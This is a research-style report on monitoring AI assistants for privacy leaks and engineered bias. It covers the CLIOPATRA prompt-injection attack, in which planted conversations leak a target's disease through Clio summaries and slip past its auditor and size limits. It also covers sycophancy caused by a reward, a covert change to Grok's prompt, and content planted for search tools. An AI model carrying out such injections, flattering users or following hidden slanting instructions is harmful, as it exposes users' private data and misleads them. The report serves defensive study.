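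When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked only 51 of the 1,835 canaries because each summary quoted very little, but those leaks exposed someone in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (96.2%). Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and had a program redact anything that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode. After these changes, no canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

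Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but redaction probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two clusters had not leaked in the undefended run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without redaction. The perfect result also makes the redaction program look better than it is, because the program had patterns for the canaries themselves. It would miss a description such as "the only dentist in the village". Since Clio's descriptions do not quote conversations, CanaryBench mainly shows what can go wrong in careless designs.

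### CLIOPATRA

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease from a list of possibilities the target has. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size. The attacker cannot see the target's conversation, but can open accounts, hold conversations that the system will analyse, and read the published descriptions. The attacker's conversations resemble the target's, so that they fall into the same cluster, and contain hidden instructions meant to make the summarising models reveal what the target wrote.

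Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on a copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They targeted 100 artificial medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease for 22% of the targets. With the cluster descriptions, the best version of the attack was right for 39% when the copy used Claude models and 81% when it used Alibaba's Qwen models.

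Those totals include lucky guesses. A more cautious attacker, who named a disease only when a description revealed one, was almost always right. This attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets with Qwen models, the paper's headline figure, but for only 17% with Claude models, which Clio uses.

The defences varied greatly in how much they helped:

- The instructions to omit private details gave partial protection. Claude's summaries still mentioned the disease in 49% of the medical conversations. In a test with secret software keys, the attack recovered 56 of 100, and in the other 44 cases the summary had already left the key out. That test was generous to the attacker, because the target conversations asked for the key to appear unchanged.
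- The minimum cluster size failed because the attacker's own conversations met it.
- The auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible rating. It reasoned that they contained no names or places, and that age and gender are common facts.
- Analysing more conversations helped most. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on Claude models succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

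The auditor failed partly because it judges whether a description would identify someone to a stranger, whereas the attacker already knew enough to recognise the target. No rating of the text alone can account for what every possible reader knows, so human reviewers would have a similar problem. A disguised version of the attack, designed to produce harmless-looking descriptions, worked almost as well on Claude models (25% of targets, compared with 26%).

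### How realistic the attack is

In 2026, Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", gave three outside research groups aggregate results, each set drawn from about 250,000 conversations, and then published those results. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data. Anthropic reports that they identified nobody, but that distinctive wording let them link one cluster to a popular open-source project. The company plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

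That audit covered attackers who only read what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic separately considered attackers who plant conversations, and judged such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. The company publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and both automated and human review. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and requires 50 per cluster, the attacker must plant about 50,000 conversations, and the target's own conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

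Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude conversations in such numbers. The distillation campaigns described earlier support the second point. Anthropic's argument still seems strong for a single study on a small random sample, but it is weaker for continuous monitoring. A monitor that runs every day has no secret sampling period, gives the attacker many attempts, and may process all the traffic.

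### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a report can reveal whatever the reader knows and whoever wrote the other conversations. It applies to a randomised procedure M that turns data into a published result. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one record, for example because one of them lacks a particular conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

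Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The result must therefore be almost equally likely with or without that record. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions that is often set to zero. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna's conversation is in the data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no published result can raise that estimate above about 2.7%. With ε = 5, a result could raise it to 60%.

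The simplest way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a noise value z is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.4b. If one record can change the count by at most 1, then b = 1/ε is enough, because changing the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε.

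The ε values of separate reports on the same data add up, so an analyst can set a limit on the total and divide it among the reports. The analyst can also compute anything from a private result without weakening its privacy, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the data.

### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that differential privacy is hard to apply to Clio because Clio's output is free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, got around this by letting the text depend only on noisy numbers. Their system, developed at Google Research, works as follows:

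1. The system summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise while computing the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.
4. In each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
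5. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so it cannot quote one. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions. A planted conversation can add at most five words from the keyword list. The list also needs protection, because a rare word on it could reveal that someone had used that word. Liu and colleagues therefore either set aside part of the privacy budget for building the list or built it from public conversations.

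The Urania paper uses a public collection of conversations to compare Urania's results with those of a simplified Clio that has no privacy guarantee. Topic coverage is the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
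| 5 | 8% |

Writing from keywords alone loses about nine percentage points, and the noise loses far more. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the weakest protection to 300 with the strongest. Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, would still allow a result to raise a suspicion from 1% to about 60%.

AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because keywords made them more focused. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the judges were choosing between poor summaries. The comparisons also don't account for the topics that Urania missed, and a monitor would miss any change in those topics. Noise can also create a cluster that contains no conversations. Urania then describes it with random keywords, and an analyst could mistake it for a new topic.

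When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, with the possible diseases as the keyword list, the attacker's confident answers became much less reliable. At ε = 25, only 48% were right with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was still 100%. Both values are far too large to give a useful formal guarantee, so the improvement at ε = 25 came from noise that happened to frustrate this attack. (Kairouz is an author of both papers.)

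### The cost of reporting every day

Monitoring is harder than a single study because each new report uses up more of the privacy budget. Suppose a provider publishes how many users received a certain kind of advice each day for a year, counting each user at most once a day, and wants ε = 1 to cover everything a person did that year. Someone who appears every day affects all 365 counts, so each count gets a budget of 1/365 and needs noise with a scale of 365, which is a standard deviation of about 516 users. Weekly counts, with each user counted at most once a week, would need a scale of only 52.

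The provider can avoid most of that noise if each person contributes only one event in the year, such as a first complaint. That event affects only one daily count, so a scale of 1 is enough. But if the provider publishes a running total each day, an event on the first day affects all 365 totals, and the scale is again 365.

Tree-based aggregation reduces the noise in running totals. The provider divides the year into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 days, and adds noise to the count for each block. Each event falls into at most nine blocks, so a noise scale of 9 is enough. To get the running total for any day, the provider adds the noisy counts for blocks that exactly cover the days so far. For day 100, these are blocks of 64, 32 and 4 days. No total in the year needs more than eight blocks, so the standard deviation of the noise is at most about 36 instead of 516.

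Adding up 365 daily counts, each with noise of scale 1, would be about as accurate as the tree, with a standard deviation of 27 at the end of the year. The tree is more accurate for longer series. With hourly reports for a year, the standard deviation is 132 for simple addition and at most 71 for the tree.

Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that, for any method with δ = 0, the expected largest error across n reports must grow at least as fast as (log n)². The binary tree mechanism's error grows at that rate, so no method with δ = 0 can do fundamentally better. Going from 365 reports to 3,650 would roughly double the error.

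This result assumes that each person contributes at most one event, but most users of an assistant contribute more. Someone who appears every day changes a 256-day block by 256 and all the blocks together by about 3,000. Each block would then need noise of that scale, and the tree's advantage would disappear.

Protecting a person takes more noise than protecting a conversation. If a report gives ε = 1 for each conversation, a person with 300 conversations is only guaranteed ε = 300, which is effectively no protection. Giving the whole person ε = 1 takes 300 times as much noise. The provider could instead use at most ten conversations per person, which would need only ten times as much noise but would give heavy users less weight. Liu and colleagues protect single conversations, and leave protecting whole users and handling continuously arriving data as open problems.

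Clio has no such budget. Anthropic considers combining results from several of its studies ineffective because each study uses a different random sample and period. It says it would revisit this if it supported studies that follow usage over time.

### Whether privacy prevents detection

Noise and minimum sizes hide some changes, mainly those in small groups. Suppose 6% of users normally receive advice to see a doctor, and the provider adds noise of scale 365, as in the daily example. The table compares a very small shift among all users with a very large one in a small group, such as speakers of a rare language. It assumes that users are independent of one another.

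| | All users | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Users a day | 10,000,000 | 500 |
| Change in the share who get the advice | 6% to 6.1% | 6% to 60% |
| Extra users who get it | 10,000 | 270 |
| Change in standard deviations, without privacy noise | 13 | 51 |
| Change in standard deviations, with privacy noise | 11 | 0.5 |

The noise is the same size however many users the provider counts, so it hardly affects detection of the shared shift but hides a change in the small group that would otherwise be obvious. If that change lasts, averaging over 30 days raises it to 2.9 standard deviations, so the noise only delays detection. For a group of 50 users, even a year of data would not be enough. A minimum group size of 1,000 users would remove both groups from the report.

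Privacy conflicts little with detecting shifts that reach everyone, but it does conflict with detecting coordinated networks of accounts and faults that affect a small community. In its safety investigations, Anthropic gives up some privacy protection for better detection by turning off Clio's audit and minimum cluster sizes. A provider could likewise run its alarms on exact counts and add noise only to the reports it publishes. Differential privacy would then protect users only from readers of those reports, and users would otherwise depend on the company's access rules and security.

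A shift is harder to explain than to detect if engineers cannot read most of the affected conversations, as happened with Claude's 2025 faults. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic found that a badly worded question could make the categories in an aggregate report misleading, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. The research groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one set of categories from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made them misleading.

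A probe panel avoids these problems because it contains no personal data, as long as the observer writes the questions rather than copying them from users. The observer can publish every question and answer, repeat the panel daily without using up a privacy budget, and let others check the classification. A panel can also partly make up for what privacy noise hides. If a provider's report cannot show a change among 500 speakers of a rare language, an outsider can ask the assistant 500 questions in that language and compare the answers with last month's. This works only for groups that differ in what they ask or how they ask it. A panel cannot show how many real people a change has reached, or detect a change tied to particular accounts, such as one caused by an assistant's stored memories of its users.

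## Telling organic consensus from engineered bias

Once monitoring has detected a real shift in an assistant's answers, people usually want to know whether someone intended it. Organic consensus is agreement among answers that arises from evidence, events or shared demand, without anyone aiming at it. If a large trial shows that a drug doesn't work and assistants stop recommending it, their new agreement is organic. Engineered bias is a slant that someone deliberately put into the answers through the assistant's training, instructions or sources. Many real cases lie somewhere between the two:

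| Cause of the shift | What someone did on purpose | Did anyone intend the slant? |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Nothing | No |
| Accidental training effect | Rewarded a style, such as playfulness | No |
| User ratings used in training | Rewarded answers that users liked | No |
| State-controlled media in the training data | Controlled what a country's media publish | Yes, but perhaps only for human readers |
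| Planted web content | Published pages for assistants to repeat | Yes, someone outside the provider |
| Altered instructions | Told the assistant to favour a position | Yes, someone with access to the system |

### The identification problem

Suppose two assistants that both search the web give answers that match even in their wording. Each advises healthy adults against taking vitamin D supplements in 20% of its answers in March and 70% in June. The first changed because its search tool began to return a large new trial that found no benefit. The second changed because an employee added an instruction to discourage supplements, while its search tool still returns only older pages.

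A two-sample test or a clustering algorithm that receives only the answers must give the same result for both assistants, because the data are the same. Bayes' rule expresses the difficulty:

odds of changed instructions after seeing the answers = odds before × P(answers | changed instructions) / P(answers | changed evidence)

Here the two probabilities are equal, so the answers do not change the odds. Collecting a million more answers to the same question would not help. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

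Other kinds of data can make organic consensus or engineered bias the more likely explanation. A new trial should change the advice for the people it studied, while a crude instruction to the assistant might also discourage supplements for people who need them. But a careful employee could write an instruction narrow enough to avoid this.

Another check is whether rival assistants' answers shifted too. Suppose one such shift in ten comes from changed instructions and the rest from changed evidence. Suppose also that rivals shift at about the same time in 90% of the cases where the evidence changed, but in only 10% of the cases where one company changed its instructions. If the rivals have not shifted, the probability of changed instructions rises from 10% to 50%. If they have shifted, that is a less reliable sign of organic consensus, because planted web pages and slanted training data can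 reach several companies' assistants at once.

### From a shared shift to a culprit

People who suspect a provider often argue that someone altered the system because the answers shifted together while the questions did not. The argument needs five premises to show that the bias was engineered.

1. *The answers really changed.* The alarm may be false, or the embedding model or AI grader may have changed instead of the assistant.
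2. *The inputs stayed the same.* A probe panel fixes the questions, but the model may also receive the date, the user's location, memories of earlier chats and fresh search results. The observer's own software may have changed too. In production traffic, the questions can shift within a category.
3. *If the same inputs now produce different answers, the system changed.* This is close to a matter of logic, provided that "the system" includes the servers. A change in server load can alter answers without any change to the model or its instructions.
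4. *If the system changed, someone altered it.* Usually someone did, by releasing an update or rerouting traffic. But one of the Claude faults of August 2025 came and went depending on unrelated factors, so the date of a shift need not match the date of any decision.
5. *Whoever altered the system meant to cause this shift.* This is often the weakest premise, because training for one purpose can change answers on other subjects, as in Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

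Even if each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Someone who claims only that the system was altered doesn't need the last premise. The answers shifting together is weak evidence for that premise, because a training accident reaches all users at once, just as an instruction does.

### The 2024 US election study

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tried to use their choice of questions to separate the effects of events from those of changes to the system. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front or "Explain your reasoning" at the end. They put the resulting 12,606 questions to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. According to Kulp (2025), this produced more than 16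 million responses.

Of the 573 questions, 415 were "exogenous", meaning that events could properly change the answer, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy. The other 158 were "endogenous", such as what the debate about healthcare was before 2024. Another 32 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and medicine were unrelated to the election. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not have caused a lasting shift in their answers.

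Cen and colleagues looked for shifts by embedding each answer and measuring its cosine distance from the average embedding of all answers to that question over the whole period. They found abrupt, lasting changes in this distance on three dates. The October 2 change appeared only in GPT-4o and occurred because OpenAI had switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version.

The other two steps remain unexplained. On September 3, the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted, most visibly in predictions and exit-poll estimates and hardly at all on the election process. On September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on exogenous questions but not on endogenous ones. For example, its estimates of opinions of Kamala Harris stopped mentioning her "net unfavorable rating" and instead mentioned "the challenges she faces in public perception". The changes were mild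 but persisted across many questions. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events.

The September 3 shift could also have come from a change on the researchers' side. They had fixed Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to dated versions, which should not change, and it would be a coincidence for two rival companies to adjust their models on the same day. According to a footnote, the study switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3. If the researchers also edited other parts of their software then, such as the shared instruction to answer in 100 words or fewer, models from several companies would have shifted together. This is conjecture, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the step, although its answers fluctuated so much that a small one could have been hard to see.

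The study also recorded a shift that clearly came from the measurement. To save money, the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens. In mid-October, GPT-4o with web search shifted on both kinds of question, and around the same time more of its answers were incomplete.

The distance measure also misses a lasting change that comes exactly halfway through the study, because the answers before and after it are equally far from the overall average and the chart shows no step. The halfway point was around September 17, so the measure probably understated the shift a week later. Comparing each day with a fixed early period would avoid this.

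### Evidence that can decide

A provider can tell the two vitamin D cases apart by asking the question again with every combination of old and new parts. The table shows the share of answers that would advise against supplements.

| | March sources, March instructions | June sources, March instructions | March sources, June instructions | June sources, June instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that found the new trial | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
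| Assistant with the new instruction | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

An outsider normally sees only the first and last columns, which are identical for both assistants. Filling in the middle columns requires saved copies of everything that shapes an answer: the model's weights, the system prompt, the serving software and the search results as they were in March.

Sometimes a combination of parts causes the shift. For example, an instruction to prefer the newest studies would have had no effect in March but a large effect once the trial appeared. The first three columns would then show 20% and the last would show 70%. Whether that counts as engineered bias depends on why someone wrote the instruction.

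Replaying questions identifies which part of the system caused a shift, but not why someone changed that part. A complete change log records who changed it, when, and their stated reason. The dates can also rule out causes, since an instruction added a week after the answers shifted was not the cause. Removing the whole system prompt is a quick check for hidden instructions, but it also removes harmless ones, so removing one line at a time is more useful.

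When the cause lies in training, there may be no line to remove. Developers often train a model with reward signals, which score its answers and make high-scoring ones more likely in future. An engineer can compare the scores of two answers to the same question, one with the suspected slant and one without. If the slanted answers consistently score higher, training will push the model towards them even though nobody wrote that preference down.

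### The goblins

OpenAI used several of these kinds of evidence to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality's share of the mentions, 66.7% from only 2.5% of responses, means that it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that if the habit of mentioning goblins were a broad internet trend, it would have spread more evenly. But users chose the Nerdy personality themselves. People who pick it may play more fantasy games and ask more questions that involve goblins, so a trend among them would also be concentrated in Nerdy responses. The personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful, could also account for part of the difference. Production figures alone cannot separate these explanations. Giving the personality to randomly chosen users, or replaying the same questions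 with and without its prompt, would show how much of the 78-fold difference comes from each.

OpenAI's reward audit compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' choices cannot explain this, since both outputs answered the same task. The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to mention goblins more often, but training would have made the word more common either way.

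OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the preference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. A neutral reward would do at least that well by chance about 1.3% of the time, and the evidence is weaker if OpenAI searched through many rewards to find this one. With hundreds of datasets, chance would not plausibly explain the result.

The audit explains why the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins but not why other personalities did. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though the Nerdy reward did not apply to samples without the prompt. This comparison again excludes users' choices. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from the samples with the prompt to those without it.

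That is the most likely explanation, but something else, such as another reward, could also have caused the parallel growth by making the words more common everywhere. A second training run without the Nerdy reward, and with everything else unchanged, would show which explanation is right. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which was a sensible fix but didn't test which of the two mattered.

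The habit also outlasted its first cause. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. It describes a loop in which a model produces a rewarded quirk, developers reuse some of the model's outputs as training examples, and the next model produces the quirk even more readily. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

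GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Although the goblins were an accident, a user who suspected that a hidden instruction had caused their sudden disappearance from Codex would have been right.

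### User ratings as a cause

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The assistant flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

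This case has features of both organic consensus and engineered bias. Approval from millions of users is a form of shared demand, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the model to flatter users. But the company chose to reward approval, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The role of the ratings is also less certain than headlines suggested, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial by itself. Retraining the model without the ratings would show how much of the effect they caused.

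Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who had the update with users of the old version. The test indicated that people liked the new version. It could not have exposed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to elicit. None of the evaluations used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. OpenAI tried to limit the damage through the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

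An outsider would have found little about the update in the public record. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

### The altered Grok prompt

The clearest deliberate case involves Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes another example, in which Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

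Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name those involved or say what happened to them.

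Users noticed within hours, without any statistical analysis, because the replies were off topic. A question about baseball, for example, led to an answer about South African farms. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, few people would have seen its effect, and those who did could have taken the answers for a summary of recent news. A probe panel would have detected the bias only if it already contained questions on that subject. Publicly known cases of engineered bias are therefore probably the clumsier ones, and they are weak evidence of how often subtler ones occur.

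An assistant's answers about its own instructions are poor evidence of what those instructions are. When CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, it answered that nobody had. A system prompt can include an instruction to deny what it contains, and a model may produce a plausible denial even without one.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. It had blamed an earlier episode that February on another unapproved change, which had made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the published prompts consist mainly of technical instructions. Publication helps outsiders only if the published text is the one the servers actually use, which they cannot check.

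### Content planted on the web

People outside the provider can slant an assistant's answers by publishing pages for its search tool to find. Companies now sell this as generative engine optimisation. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed one such service getting major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category within days. A fictitious product makes a good test because nobody could have honestly recommended it.

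Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, measured one of these operations. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a commercial vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts that wrote about the same brands, and repeated the process. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. A single article usually looked ordinary, but the accounts could be detected because they posted about the same obscure brand on the same day or used the same titles.

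In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants from China and the United States questions that the articles were designed to answer. Of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from an account known to belong to the network. Counting every page that names the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Both figures apply only to questions the network had targeted.

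In a further set of questions, assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, this association doesn't show that the articles had an effect. A fairer comparison would use similar small brands that had bought no articles.

Distinctive wording is better evidence of influence. When asked to rank road bike makers, Baidu's Wenxin assistant described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs, with a client of the network as king. On one platform alone, 107 accounts had used the phrase in the titles of 254 articles, and 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers named the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Wenxin is unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently.

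### Planting or a lack of other sources

Planted political content has led to more disagreement. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish huge amounts of propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Some researchers call the suspected strategy "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the people who coined the term, refers only to the network's "potential intent". The network could be publishing millions of pages to influence chatbots, search engines, or the officials who pay for the websites.

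*LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes instead that the citations result from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search tool returns whatever exists. The researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

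The 34 responses that cited Pravda sites came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. This argument has a gap similar to the one in OpenAI's argument about internet trends. Someone who plants content will succeed first where there is little competition, and may choose obscure topics for that reason. A data void explains why a search tool finds the page, but not why someone published it. The study shows that the rate of the problem on its prompts was much lower than 33%, and that publishing reliable information on neglected topics should help whatever the motive was.

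Planted pages may also enter a model's training data, and blocking the website afterwards does not remove them. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

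A model does not necessarily absorb text that is in the archive. A large Meta model could complete a Russian state-media article about biological laboratories almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the test cannot show whether models absorb Pravda's content. DFRLab's prediction that this material will "almost certainly skew" future models goes beyond its evidence.

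### State-controlled media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines a slant whose creators may not have had AI assistants in mind. Governments control newspapers mainly to influence citizens, but model developers later collect the articles as training data. In one large public training collection, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

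The researchers tested whether such texts change answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on them. After training on 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of existing models, because only the extra training differed. It does not measure the effect on commercial models, whose training data mixes such documents with vastly more text.

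The evidence for those models is indirect. In 75.3% of comparisons, human annotators judged answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government than answers to the same questions in English. Across 37 countries, models' answers about governments were also more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the international result is a correlation.

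Comparing an assistant with its rivals is less informative when they share a slant from their training data. If several companies train on the same newspapers, their assistants can agree without independent evidence and without any company intending it. Agreement between the assistants makes a secret instruction at one company less likely, but it does not show that the consensus is organic.

### What counts as neutral

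An analyst can measure a shift without deciding which position is right, but needs a standard to call an answer biased. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measurement of political bias in late 2025, using different standards.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats neutrality as objectivity that does not depend on how the user phrases the question. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the answers for five faults:

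- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

The newest models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

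Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats neutrality as equal treatment of opposing requests. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to defend the Democratic and the Republican healthcare policy. A Claude model judged whether both answers had similar depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little. Some models also ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with the Claude grader 92% of the time, though this doesn't show that their shared standard is right.

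The standards can conflict. An assistant that enthusiastically supports whatever each user believes treats both sides equally, so it could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying users' views. Anthropic separately reports how often answers acknowledge the other side. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, an objective assistant would defend that side better, and a test of equal treatment would count this against it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

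OpenAI also applied its method to production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, so the rate among political responses may be higher. If 1% of responses concerned politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those. The test also excluded answers based on web search, where planted content has its most direct effect.

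Neutrality in these systems is also engineered. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics without revealing a partisan position and adds similar instructions to its system prompt. If Claude became more reserved about its opinions after an update, an outsider could correctly conclude that the change was deliberate. Whether it was a correction or a new bias would depend on the standard used to judge it, which cannot be determined by a statistical test.

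### When the provider is the suspect

Providers hold almost all the evidence that can decide these cases. OpenAI investigated its own models' mentions of goblins and its sycophantic update, and xAI investigated the change to Grok's prompt. OpenAI's accounts include unflattering admissions, which is some reason to believe them. But a provider that had slanted its answers on purpose would have both the evidence and a motive to withhold it.

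The motive for engineering bias can be commercial as well as political. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. If ChatGPT then began to favour an advertiser's products, OpenAI would have the most information about why, but it would also be the least independent investigator.

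Outsiders can send test questions, but usually to a system somewhat different from the one users see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, and repeated every request through the company's API a fraction of a second later. For the same question, the website and the API shared on average only 12.0% of their displayed source domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference would appear between two identical requests to the same website, since search results and recommended products also vary between repetitions, but API answers are still weak evidence about what shoppers see.

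Cen and colleagues decided against testing the websites in 2024 because of limits on the number of questions and because chatbots adapted to past conversations, so they would have needed new accounts every day. The API study they ran instead still cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. By September 2026, researchers could automate logged-out sessions with a fresh browser profile each time. But ChatGPT's website did not show logged-out users which model had answered, and such sessions leave out memory and other personal settings. Tang and colleagues could not test ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's widely used assistants, because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

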